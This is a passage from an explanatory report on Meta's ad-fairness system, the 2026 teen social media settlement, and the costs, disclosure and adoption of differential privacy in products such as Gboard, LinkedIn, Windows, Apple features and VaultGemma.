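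This looks like nominal adoption, in which Meta announced that it had extended the system but set it too weakly to have much effect. The test used only one ad, which had nothing to do with jobs or loans, so the system might do better on real job ads. But the same ad had a variance well below 10% under the housing label, so the choice of ad can't fully explain the result. Meta hasn't published targets for employment and credit, and it may tolerate more variance there.

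### A cheaper way to balance an audience

The researchers tested whether balancing an ad's audience had to reduce its reach. They ran four separate $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They made this comparison 36 times.

In the vast majority of comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group and cost less per person. A plausible reason is that each small campaign can still buy the cheapest impressions within its own group, so the auction keeps most of its efficiency. Meta's system instead adjusts bids within a single campaign and may pay a premium to reach people in underrepresented groups.

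An equal budget doesn't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Most advertisers also don't know the race of the people they target, and the number of campaigns multiplies with every characteristic they balance. Meta could split budgets for them using its existing estimates of race, but allocating money explicitly by race might expose it to a claim of intentional discrimination, whereas its current module never receives a viewer's race. The researchers don't offer budget-splitting as a finished solution, but it shows that part of the 12% comes from how Meta chose to build its system. Meta has little reason to look for a cheaper method while advertisers pay.

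### After the supervision ended

Court supervision ended on 27 June 2026, which should have been a good test of why Meta used the system. If the court was the main reason, Meta could now weaken the adjustments or turn them off.

It is unclear whether Meta has done so. The Justice Department last updated its page on the case in January 2025. As of 21 May 2026, Meta's rules for advertisers, *Special Ad Categories*, still required labels for housing, employment and financial ads, and still barred those advertisers from choosing an audience by gender, ZIP code or, in most cases, age. But that version was published a month before supervision ended, and it doesn't mention the Variance Reduction System. Meta could keep the labels and targeting limits but stop adjusting bids without advertisers being able to see the change.

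The results for employment and credit ads suggest that Meta would relax the system for housing too. But Meta might keep it there, because the company has already paid to build it, advertisers bear most of the running cost, and the Fair Housing Act still applies. Anyone could check by repeating the paired ads under the housing label; the original 36 pairs had a total budget of $1,440.

### Feeds without personal predictions

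Meta also uses predictions about each user to rank the posts in its feeds. A non-personalised feed doesn't use these predictions and might, for example, show the newest posts first. People would probably spend less time on such a feed and see fewer ads, so Meta itself would bear the loss from less accurate ranking.

Meta has offered such a feed in the European Union since 2023. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) describes it as part of the company's compliance with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Users have to opt in, and Meta can keep showing a personalised feed to everyone who doesn't.

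Making a non-personalised feed the default can reduce time spent on a platform much more than offering it as an option. As an invented example, suppose that people who use such a feed spend 20% less time on the platform. Total time falls by 1% if 5% of users choose the feed, but by 18% if it is the default and 90% of users keep it. People tend to keep default settings, so a company can offer the feed as an option for years and lose very little usage.

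In November 2025 Meta (2025) challenged California's restrictions on personalised feeds in court, arguing that they violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A company can object to a law on principle, but it is more likely to go to court if it also expects the law to cost it money.

### The August 2026 settlement

Nine months later, Meta agreed to offer American teenagers a non-personalised feed. State attorneys general had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing.

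Press reports give different totals because they count different things. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1bn. A separate agreement with Texas adds more than $1bn, for about $18bn in all. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed part of the main agreement at $12bn, with roughly another $5bn depending on what Meta's rivals do. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's own figures as $12.7bn guaranteed and $5.3bn conditional, for a total of $18bn. News From The States reports that $459.3m of the money settles claims unrelated to teenagers, over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that improperly obtained Facebook users' data.

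Accounts also differ on when the agreement took effect. A Fortune commentary (2026) said it was awaiting the judge's approval two days after the announcement, while the trade site PPC Land reports that the court entered the judgment on 26 August and that it took effect the next day.

The guaranteed $12bn is about 100,000 times the 2022 penalty, but Meta could have lost far more. The states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta settles landmark lawsuit for $18B*, puts the possible claims at more than $1 trillion. Even if Meta could have lost only $200bn, a 6% chance of that loss would equal an expected loss of $12bn. The design changes add to the cost of settling, but settling could still have been reasonable even if Meta expected to win.

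Evidence from the trial suggests that people at Meta thought about regulation this way. The day before the settlement, the states questioned one of Instagram's design directors about a 2023 slide deck on the company's response to government rules. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine," according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The director had co-written the deck but didn't remember writing that line. One slide doesn't establish company policy, but a firm with this attitude could pay a $115,054 penalty and still not comply.

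The settlement affects how long teenagers use the platforms more than how Meta ranks the posts they see. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18. By default, they get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must hide like counts and block notifications during school hours and at night. An independent auditor will check compliance, with access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. This is much more access than Guidehouse had, but Bansal and Hendrix quote an expert who expects the audit reports to stay confidential.

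The change to ranking is weaker because the personalised feed remains the default. Meta has to offer teenagers a non-personalised feed and, according to News From The States, regularly present them with the choice. Shahid, who works for the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, argues that Meta should have had to switch off personalisation for every new teen account, as it must switch off like counts. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified at the trial that the company had struggled to get teenagers to choose its "Take a Break" feature. If the new feed is no more popular, it will do little for teenagers and cost Meta almost nothing.

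Europe's experience also suggests that an optional feed doesn't satisfy regulators for long. In July 2026, about three years after Meta introduced an optional feed there, the European Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram breaches the Digital Services Act.

### Terms that depend on rivals

Some of Meta's obligations become stricter if its competitors accept similar ones. The daily limit drops from two hours to one, and the night-time block grows from six hours to nine (10pm to 7am). Meta then also owes the states the remaining $5bn or so. According to Bansal and Hendrix, TikTok, YouTube and Snap must take on "substantively equivalent obligations" and make comparable payments for this to happen. Meta's account in Fortune mentions only TikTok and YouTube. The feed option doesn't depend on what rivals do, perhaps because Meta didn't expect it to drive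 many teenagers away.

Meta has been campaigning for its rivals to sign, with an open letter and a series of advertisements, even though this would cost it another $5bn. The campaign makes commercial sense because a time limit costs a platform more if teenagers can spend the rest of the evening on a competitor's app. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two-hour limit costs Meta $2bn a year while its rivals have no limit, and that a one-hour limit would cost it only $1bn a year if every platform had one. The extra $5bn, spread over ten years, would add $0.5bn a year, so Meta would lose $1.5bn a year under the stricter rules instead of $2bn. The campaign may also be an attempt to shift blame.

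The rivals have the opposite incentive, because as long as they stay out, they can pick up the teenagers Meta turns away. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calls the arrangement a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by holding out whatever the other does. It argues that Congress, not the companies, should set such rules. But legislation had proved difficult, and Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the settlement delivered a framework lawmakers had long wanted but couldn't require.

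The rivals could change their minds under the threat of being sued themselves. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, describes their choice as either paying about $5.3bn and changing their designs now or fighting the states in court later. TikTok refused to run some of Meta's advertisements about the settlement, but at the end of September it agreed to time limits for teenagers in Alabama, in a deal that Agence France-Presse described as modelled on Meta's. An agreement with one state probably isn't enough to trigger Meta's stricter terms, since the condition also covers YouTube and Snap.

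## How does differential privacy work in products, and what does it cost?

Meta adds random noise to the audience measurements behind its Variance Reduction System to avoid exposing individual users. Differential privacy is a mathematical way to decide how much noise is enough. Apple, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have all used it, with very different settings. The loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing for a phone keyboard to the equivalent of several years of progress for a language model.

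Publishing only totals can still expose individuals. LinkedIn lets marketers look up which articles a group of members has been reading. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a marketer who asks for the top articles among chief executives in India, then asks again about chief executives in India or at LinkedIn. The second group has one extra person, so subtracting the first set of counts from the second reveals what LinkedIn's chief executive has been reading. A rule against reporting on small groups wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are large.

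### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them includes a particular person's data. A procedure M, which adds noise and releases a result, is differentially private if this holds for every set S of possible results, whichever of the two datasets comes first:

*Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ*

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy loss parameter, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, which LinkedIn sets at one in ten billion for each query. If δ is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it. That factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 3 at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), 55 at ε = 4 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

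The factor limits what an observer can learn. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a certain woman's data is in the dataset. After seeing a result released at an ε of ln 3, the observer can be at most 75% sure that her data is included. At an ε of 4 the limit is 98%, and at 8 it is 99.97%. Most results will reveal much less than these limits allow.

A company also has to choose the privacy unit, which is the data that the guarantee covers, such as everything about one user, one day of a user's activity or a single event. The choice matters because privacy losses add up over repeated releases. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Damien Desfontaines compares a system with an ε of 0.2 for each user's day to one with an ε of 3 for each user's month. The first protects any single day better, but its losses can add up to 6 over 30 days, so the second protects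 the whole month better.

### Noise on the device or on the server

In the central model of differential privacy, a company collects users' true data and adds noise to the results it releases. In the local model, each user's device adds noise before sending anything, so the company never holds the true data. Users don't have to trust the company as much, but the results are far less accurate.

The simplest local method is randomised response. Suppose a company wants to count how many of its 10,000 users have some trait, with ε set to ln 3. Each phone sends the true answer with probability ¾ and the opposite answer with probability ¼. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a user with the trait as from one without it, which is the largest ratio the definition allows at this ε.

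Say 2,000 users have the trait. On average, 1,500 of their phones send "yes", and so do 2,000 of the other 8,000 phones, for a total of 3,500. The company knows the probabilities, so it can work backwards:

*estimated count = (3,500 − ¼ × 10,000) ÷ ½ = 2,000*

The number of "yes" answers varies by chance. Each answer has a variance of ¾ × ¼, so their total has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 3/16), or about 43. Calculating the estimate involves dividing by ½, which doubles this to a typical error of about 87 people.

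In the central model, the company counts the 2,000 users exactly and adds one random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. One person can change the count by at most 1, so noise with a scale of 1/ε is enough for the privacy guarantee. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.3 people. The local method's error is 67 times as large for the same ε.

| Group size | People with the trait | Typical error, noise on devices | Typical error, noise on server |
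|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 8.7 (43% of the count) | 1.3 (6%) |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 87 (4%) | 1.3 (0.06%) |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 866 (0.4%) | 1.3 (0.0006%) |

Small groups and small firms lose the most accuracy under either method. With noise added on devices, the firm with 10,000 users would have to raise its ε from 1.1 to about 4.9 to match the percentage error of a firm with a million. Its users' phones would then send the true answer more than 99% of the time.

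### Training a model with noise

A language model can memorise rare passages from its training data, such as someone's address, and reproduce them later. Differential privacy can limit this too. In ordinary training, the software repeatedly takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the model's internal numbers, and applies the average change. Private training adds three steps:

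1. **Clip each contribution.** The software treats each change as a list of numbers with a length and shrinks any that exceed a cap. With a cap of 5, the change (6, 8), which has a length of 10, becomes (3, 4).
2. **Add noise.** The software adds random numbers to the sum of the clipped changes, in proportion to the cap, so that nobody can tell whether a given contribution was there.
3. **Track the total loss.** An accounting formula combines the privacy loss from every round of training, and the developer sets the noise so that the total stays within the chosen ε.

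Clipping reduces accuracy by limiting the influence of unusual examples, and noise reduces it by moving the model slightly in the wrong direction each round. Bigger batches spread the same noise over more people. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares two settings on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. One used 500 phones per round, with noise 0.54 times the cap on each phone's contribution. The other used 6,500 phones per round, with noise 7 times the cap. The noise per phone was nearly identical, and the larger setting was about as accurate or slightly better. But its total noise was 13 times as large relative to the cap, so it gave each user much more privacy. A keyboard company with few users couldn't run rounds this large.

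Google trains Gboard's models by federated learning, and each round uses several thousand phones that are charging and on an unmetered connection. The typed text stays on the phone (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, 2023). But federated learning alone doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy. The model changes the phones send back can carry traces of the text, and the finished model can still memorise it. So the phones limit the size of their changes, and Google's server adds noise to the total. For two of the models, Google also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many phones' changes, but this made training noticeably slower.

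### What Gboard lost

Xu and colleagues compared the private models with the ones already in use by giving them to real users. In three markets, the older model was a similar neural network trained without differential privacy:

| Next-word prediction | Change in how often users picked a suggestion | Change in how often a suggestion matched the word typed |
|---|---|---|
| US English | −0.39% | +0.11% |
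| Brazilian Portuguese | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| Indian English | +0.19% | +0.40% |

By these measures, the loss of accuracy was close to zero. But Google first trained the private models on public web pages, which may have made up for some of the loss from privacy. In five European markets, the private models did much better than the old ones, with a 12% gain in accuracy for German, because they replaced simple counts of word sequences with neural networks.

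The results also depend on Gboard's large number of users. Another set of its private models re-ranks candidate words while someone types. The Russian model had about 6.6 million devices available and an ε of 5.1. The model for Portuguese in Portugal, trained with the same method, had only about 0.8 million devices and an ε of 9.6, which means weaker privacy. Every training round needed 6,500 phones, so the Portuguese phones had to take part again sooner, after as few as 54 rounds compared with 327 for Russian.

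Google decided the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. By 2023, all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees, and a new policy required them for all future Gboard language models.

### What LinkedIn, Microsoft and Apple gave up

LinkedIn adds noise on its server, with an ε of 0.15 for each number or ranked item it returns. The noise in a count has a standard deviation of about 19. A marketer looking up an article with 1,000 readers will typically see a figure off by 2%, while a count of 50 could easily be off by a third.

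Each marketer also has a monthly budget of about 3,000 of these results, which prevents them from averaging out the noise by asking many questions. Adding up the ε for each result would give a monthly total of 450, but a tighter formula gives 34.9. Before enforcing the budget, Rogers and colleagues checked past usage and found that more than 93% of marketers would be unaffected by it, so for most customers the noise was the only drawback. At the time of the paper, only a group of trusted users had access to the service.

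Microsoft has used the local model since 2017 to learn how long people spend in Windows apps. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes how each computer sends one bit per app every six hours. The longer the person has used the app, the more likely the bit is 1. The ε per report is 0.686 for a single app and 1.672 for any number of apps together.

Their error formula implies that if app use can range from zero to six hours, the estimated average across a million computers will be within about 89 seconds of the truth at least 95% of the time. With 10,000 computers, the margin is about 15 minutes, which could be longer than most people use the app.

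If a computer added new noise to every report, Microsoft could average the reports to find out how long the computer's owner used an app. Windows therefore draws a noisy answer once for each level of use, stores it and sends it again whenever use returns to that level. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this technique, called memoisation, breaks the formal definition of differential privacy over time. Microsoft can tell from a changed answer that the person's habits changed, though not what they were before or after. The computer sometimes flips the stored answer before sending it, to make it harder to tell when the change happened.

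Apple also adds noise on the device. Apple's *Differential Privacy*, an archived overview from the time of iOS 11, gives an ε of 4 for a report on emoji use, with one report a day. The phone turns the emoji into a row of bits and flips each bit with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), or about 1.8% when ε is 4. For reports on which types of health data people edit, ε is 2. Apple removes identifiers, doesn't store IP addresses and keeps the reports for up to 18 months. The overview lists the ten most popular emoji among US English speakers, but doesn't state how much the noise reduces accuracy.

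In 2025 Apple extended the approach to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes the new uses, including one for Genmoji, which draws a custom emoji from a written description. Apple queries the phones of users who have opted in to find out whether a certain phrase has appeared there, and the phones sometimes send a random answer. These random answers add enough noise that Apple can detect a phrase only if hundreds of people use it, so the loss of accuracy affects people with unusual requests.

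Apple can't use this method for emails, because people rarely write identical ones. Instead, a language model writes many artificial emails on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple sends a numerical summary of each one to a small number of phones. Each phone compares the summaries with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal about which is closest. Apple learns which artificial emails are most typical and uses them to test or train its models, without collecting any real ones. Apple doesn't report how much worse this works than using real emails.

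### The gap for a language model

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, gives a much better idea of what differential privacy can cost. It has a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was then the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues' *VaultGemma* (2025), compares it with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a slightly larger OpenAI model from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

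| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| ARC-e (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma averages about 14 points less than Gemma 3 across the seven benchmarks in the report. The biggest gap is in factual recall, which makes sense because a model that can't depend much on any one passage has trouble learning facts that appear in only a few. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, say private training is about five years behind ordinary training.

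Some of the gap probably has other causes. Google trained VaultGemma with the data and much of the design of Gemma 2, an older model, so a fairer comparison would be with a Gemma 2 of the same size. Google also shortened the training passages to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) to free computing power for larger batches.

Those batches each held about 518,000 passages, and training ran for 100,000 rounds. Google used 2,048 of its AI chips to process around 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the training data. Sinha and McKenna advise developers who want privacy to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they otherwise would. A company that trains with differential privacy therefore pays for more computing and gets a weaker model.

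In return, Google got a model that didn't appear to memorise anything. The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it would continue with the next 50, allowing for small differences. They found no matches, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some passages.

VaultGemma's formal guarantee is an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens, not for each person. The model learns essentially nothing about a phone number that appears in only one passage, but it may still learn one that appears on many web pages. Some documents also appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For a short document with seven copies, the combined ε could reach 14.

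Google released VaultGemma mainly to encourage research. The model is good evidence of how much differential privacy reduces accuracy, but it doesn't show that a company would accept such a loss in a product that has to compete.

### What companies disclose

Companies have often been slow to reveal their settings. After Apple announced its use of differential privacy in 2016, digital-rights campaigners and academics asked it to publish its total privacy loss. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017), which studied the software directly, reports that Apple did not. Apple has since published settings for several features, but accounts differ. The archived overview implies a daily ε of 8 for learning new words, while Desfontaines lists 16. Apple's article on Apple Intelligence gives no ε.

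Rogers and colleagues collected the published settings of several products in 2020 and worked out what each would add up to over a month:

| Product | Noise added on | Epsilon | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, homepages | Device | 0.534 per report | 769 |
| Apple Safari, web domains | Device | 8 per day | 240 |
| Apple, emoji | Device | 4 per day | 120 |
| Microsoft Windows, use of one app | Device | 0.686 per six hours | 82.2 |
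| Google, pandemic mobility reports | Server | 2.64 per day | 79.2 |
| LinkedIn, article readership | Server | 0.15 per result | 34.9 |

The LinkedIn figure is for one marketer. If two marketers shared their results, the limit would roughly double. Google has since retired the Chrome system.

Desfontaines also lists products whose published settings are incomplete. Google doesn't give the parameters for the Maps feature that shows how busy a place is. It says the ε for a model that helps Android users select text is "in the hundreds", but not what unit it covers. Apple reports an ε of 1 for learning which scenes people photograph at popular places, also without a unit. Microsoft hasn't given settings for Workplace Analytics, but one of its blog posts suggests a standard ε of 4 for machine learning on each user's data over six months.

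Researchers have been building a public registry to make such settings easier to find. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, filled a prototype with 21 of the 42 or more deployments that another survey had found in papers and blog posts. Tier 1 of their scheme requires only basic facts such as the product's name and purpose, Tier 2 adds the privacy unit and ε, and Tier 3 asks for details such as how privacy losses add up. A company can appear in the registry without revealing its ε. According to OpenDP's *Deployments Registry*, the live version, a tier reflects how much a company has disclosed, not how good its system is. Harvard's engineering school says the entries are self-reported.

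In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), Nanayakkara and colleagues showed the prototype registry to 16 people who had built or evaluated differential privacy systems. The participants rated more transparent deployments more highly, which gives companies some reason to disclose. But they also worried that an entry could attract regulators or invite more scrutiny. Companies with weak privacy settings have the most to fear from this, so the public record probably makes typical settings look stronger than they are.

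The US standards agency, NIST, has proposed hosting the registry. Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) published a draft for comment in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, and Howarth's conference slides gave an approximate launch date of August 2026. Entries would remain voluntary under the community-driven design.

### When is a large epsilon only nominal?

Rogers and colleagues accept that the guarantee means little once ε exceeds about 1. At LinkedIn's monthly total ε of 34.9, a result could be more than a quadrillion times as likely with someone's data as without it. That bound alone gives almost no protection, and most of the other totals are larger.

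LinkedIn's engineers argue that judging a whole system by one number is too simple. A strict limit might let a marketer see a single top-ten list before using up the privacy budget, and the company would probably not offer that product. The engineers chose the ε for each result by considering specific attacks. For example, a marketer could ask the same question every day for 30 days and average the answers. At an ε of 0.15, this would reveal the exact count about 11% of the time, and only if the underlying data stayed the same all month. At an ε of 2, the same attack would work about 95% of the time. LinkedIn could still have advertised differential privacy at that setting, but the adoption would have been nominal.

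The monthly totals can also overstate the risk because they assume the worst case. For Windows, the figure of 82.2 assumes that a person's app use changes between reports, so that each report reveals something new. Ding and colleagues looked at 3 million users over 31 days and found that, at the coarsest settings, more than 2 million kept to a single level of use for each app studied. Memoisation protects these people much better than it would in the worst case. Depending on the settings, though, between 1% and 5% of users had patterns shared with at most one other person, and memoisation protects them less.

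Noise added on each device can protect people more than the device's ε suggests if a company mixes many people's reports together. Google's system for discovering new words for Gboard has an ε of 10 on each phone. Desfontaines reports that this corresponds to a central ε of 0.32 for each word, because an observer sees only the combined result. A person can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, so their total ε can be much higher. If someone could see a single phone's report, the guarantee would be only the ε of 10.

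These defences seem right, but they make the company's other safeguards more important, and outsiders usually can't check those. For example, the daily ε of 4 for Apple's emoji reports gives weak protection if Apple can link a month of reports to one phone, and much stronger protection if it removes identifiers, as it says it does. Much of the protection then comes from Apple's data handling rather than from the noise.

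A large ε can therefore reasonably be called nominal when the noise doesn't stop realistic attacks and the company hasn't shown that anything else does. By this standard, LinkedIn's setting isn't nominal against the attacks its engineers describe. An ε in the hundreds with no stated unit, as for Google's text-selection model, is nominal on the published evidence, though the way Google combines reports may protect people better than the number implies. Apple Intelligence's requirement that hundreds of people use a phrase suggests that the noise has a real effect, but without an ε nobody outside Apple can calculate how strong the guarantee is.

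## Why did some firms adopt differential privacy while most did without it?

A few very large technology companies make most of the well-known commercial products that use differential privacy. Schneider and colleagues argue that other firms have largely not adopted it or other techniques for making data less personal, and still analyse real customer records inside secure cloud systems. They attribute this to the fact that anonymisation requires custom work, reduces profit and competes with cheaper protections. They also suspect that the companies that did adopt differential privacy often wanted to improve their brands.

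### How well the argument fits the record

A company can buy encryption off the shelf and apply it to almost any data, but it may have to tailor differential privacy to each use. A retailer that wants to share sales records with a market research firm has to choose which dataset to protect, whether to protect each transaction, customer or shop, which variables to cover, which mathematical standard to use and how much noise to add. It may have to choose differently if it also shares records with an investor who wants to predict hourly foot traffic. Researchers have defined more than 200 versions of differential privacy, each suited to particular cases.

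The deployments partly support this. LinkedIn had to design a monthly limit on queries, and Microsoft had to find a way to reuse stored answers in Windows. Neither solution would help train a keyboard model. But Google used much the same method to train Gboard models for several languages, then required differential privacy for all future Gboard models. A company with many similar products can reuse the custom work across them.

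The claim about profit is true only for some products. Noise that hides a customer also hides whatever was useful about that customer, so Schneider and colleagues expect the method to work only when a company's questions are much broader than one person. A company can use it to report how common a disease is in a major city, but the noise will probably ruin GPS coordinates with four decimal places, which locate someone to within about 11 metres. The results for Google's models fit this pattern. Gboard relies on what millions of people type and lost almost no accuracy, while VaultGemma did worst on facts that appear in few passages. Cummings and Sarathy (2024) write in *Centering Policy and Practice* that advertisers may be unable to work with noisy figures for market share or ad revenue.

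Alternatives to differential privacy include access controls, encryption, deletion policies and contracts with data users. Most of them leave the data exact, so they don't reduce accuracy. They work well against outsiders, but not against people who are supposed to have access. A LinkedIn marketer who subtracts one count from another is using the service as LinkedIn intended. Uber has a similar problem with its own staff. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) says that Uber uses differential privacy to stop analysts from stalking customers. A company that rarely shows results to people it doesn't fully trust can reasonably rely on access controls instead.

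Branding seems the weakest of the four points as a general explanation. It doesn't account for Uber's internal controls, which customers never see, or for the effort LinkedIn's engineers made to address specific attacks. It is more convincing for products whose epsilon is very large or undisclosed. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) raises the concern that companies may use the differential privacy label to imply a guarantee that their settings don't provide.

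### What the law asks for

No major privacy law appears to require differential privacy. In *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, comes fairly close to ruling out such a duty. Under this guidance, organisations don't have to adopt the newest technologies, and they can anonymise data without any of the techniques it covers. They may consider cost when choosing a technique, but cost doesn't excuse having no protection at all.

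Firms do have a legal reason to anonymise data, since data protection rules don't apply to truly anonymous information. The ICO's *About this guidance* (2025), which introduces its advice on anonymisation, tests whether the risk of identifying someone is "sufficiently remote". Differential privacy expresses privacy loss as a number, epsilon, but a firm's lawyers can't look up how small epsilon must be to pass this yes-or-no test. The ICO also warns that the method doesn't necessarily make data anonymous. In its example, a yearly release uses ten queries with an epsilon of 0.1 each. The privacy loss is 1 in the first year and 5 after five years, so a release that passes the test at first might fail it later.

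The American position is similar. In March 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published final guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, meant to help organisations judge claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could ever be re-identified. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said there was "no simple answer" to how much accuracy to give up for privacy. Federal agencies have had the same difficulty as private firms. In *Accelerating differential privacy deployment in the federal government*, McCormick and Khanna complain that official guidance encouraged agencies to investigate the method without explicitly approving it as a way to make data less sensitive. An agency could therefore pay to add noise and still have to restrict access to the results. Both work for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which may gain from wider use of the method.

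Regulation gives firms little reason to adopt differential privacy. A regulator may treat privacy technology as a reason to reduce a fine, according to MLex's *Privacy-enhancing technologies cut risks but are no silver bullet*, but a firm could probably get a similar reduction with a cheaper measure.

Liability gives some firms a better reason to adopt differential privacy. Cummings and Sarathy think executives are unlikely to adopt it on ethical grounds alone, and suggest telling them that it can help them avoid lawsuits and subpoenas. If users' phones add the noise, the company never holds the original answers, so it can't lose them in a breach or hand them over to a court. A company that adds noise on its own server gets no such protection, because it collects the original answers first. Even when phones add the noise, the protection depends on epsilon. At an epsilon of about 1, enough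 of the stored answers are false that no single answer is strong evidence, but at 4 a thief could treat nearly all of them as true.

### Noisy data or no data

The loss of accuracy described so far comes from using noisy data instead of exact data, which a company may have no acceptable way to get. People would object if a phone maker collected their emails, and its lawyers might too. When the realistic alternative is to learn nothing, noisy data is an improvement.

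In an invented example, exact statistics on what people type would be worth $10m a year to a phone maker. Noisy statistics would be worth $7m, and the system that produces them would cost $2m a year to run, leaving $5m. With the same noise, differential privacy would cost the company $5m a year if it could otherwise have the exact statistics for free, but earn it $5m a year if it would otherwise collect nothing.

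Apple's use of artificial emails fits the second case, because Apple learns which topics are typical without collecting real messages. The same logic applies to releasing data, where the ICO accepts that privacy technologies can allow organizations to share datasets that would otherwise be too sensitive. McCormick and Khanna imagine a health agency that gives outside doctors a noisy version of a model and keeps a more accurate version for its own researchers.

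Gboard is a less clear case, because in some markets Google could have kept using a similar model trained without differential privacy. It gave up that option but lost almost no accuracy.

Most companies don't have this private benefit. A shop must keep exact records of who bought what to deliver the goods and handle refunds. Once it has those records, adding noise can only make its own analysis worse. Uber needs exact locations to send a car, so it can't add noise on customers' phones, but it can still limit what its analysts learn. The typical firm already owns exact data it can use instead of noisy data, which probably explains more of the low adoption than the difficulty of the mathematics does.

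One objection is that having "no data" is partly the company's choice. Many companies ask for consent in a long form and collect the exact data. Apple may treat emails as off limits because it markets itself as the private option. If so, the benefit of differential privacy to Apple depends on what its customers want.

### Do users reward it?

Cummings and colleagues ran two online surveys, with 2,424 respondents in total, to test whether people value differential privacy. Each respondent imagined either that a friend asked for their salary on behalf of a pay-transparency initiative or that a doctor asked to pass their medical records to a research charity.

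The first survey told respondents how likely their information was to leak to particular people or organisations, and asked whether they would share it. They were more willing to share when certain leaks couldn't happen, including some that differential privacy can prevent, so people seem to want the protection it offers.

The second survey told people that differential privacy would protect their information. The researchers collected 76 descriptions of the technique from companies, government agencies, news outlets and academic papers, then wrote six typical ones. Each respondent saw one of the six, except for a control group that was told nothing about protection. None of the descriptions made people more willing to share their information. The descriptions did raise expectations of privacy, but each did so for different kinds of leaks, often not the ones a respondent was worried about.

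An earlier set of experiments found the opposite. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, Xiong and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine an app that requested medically relevant information. The promise of differential privacy made them more willing to share, particularly sensitive items such as substance use and income. Cummings and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the methods. Xiong's team checked whether participants had understood the description, showed it again to those who hadn't, and excluded anyone who failed a second time. People who understand the promise may well respond to it, but phone users don't have to pass a comprehension test before they are asked for data.

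The second result is therefore a better guide to what a company can expect from an announcement. Both teams recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose workers are more representative of younger and better-educated Americans than of the rest of the public. Both also asked about imaginary situations, and people may behave differently when deciding whether to give a real app their data.

If announcements don't make people share more, companies may be advertising differential privacy because they misjudge their customers. They may also be addressing journalists, regulators and business partners, who are more likely to know what the term means. Either way, the surveys give firms little reason to choose a strong privacy setting, since most users didn't respond even to the name.

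### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau, which has no competitors or profits to consider, also adopted differential privacy. Title 13 of the US Code requires it to keep people's answers confidential, but it also publishes detailed statistics that others use to draw electoral districts and distribute money. In earlier censuses, it swapped some data between households without disclosing the details of the method. After simulating attacks on its own data, it concluded that older methods were no longer enough. A large team spent more than five years making the switch for a census with seven questions.

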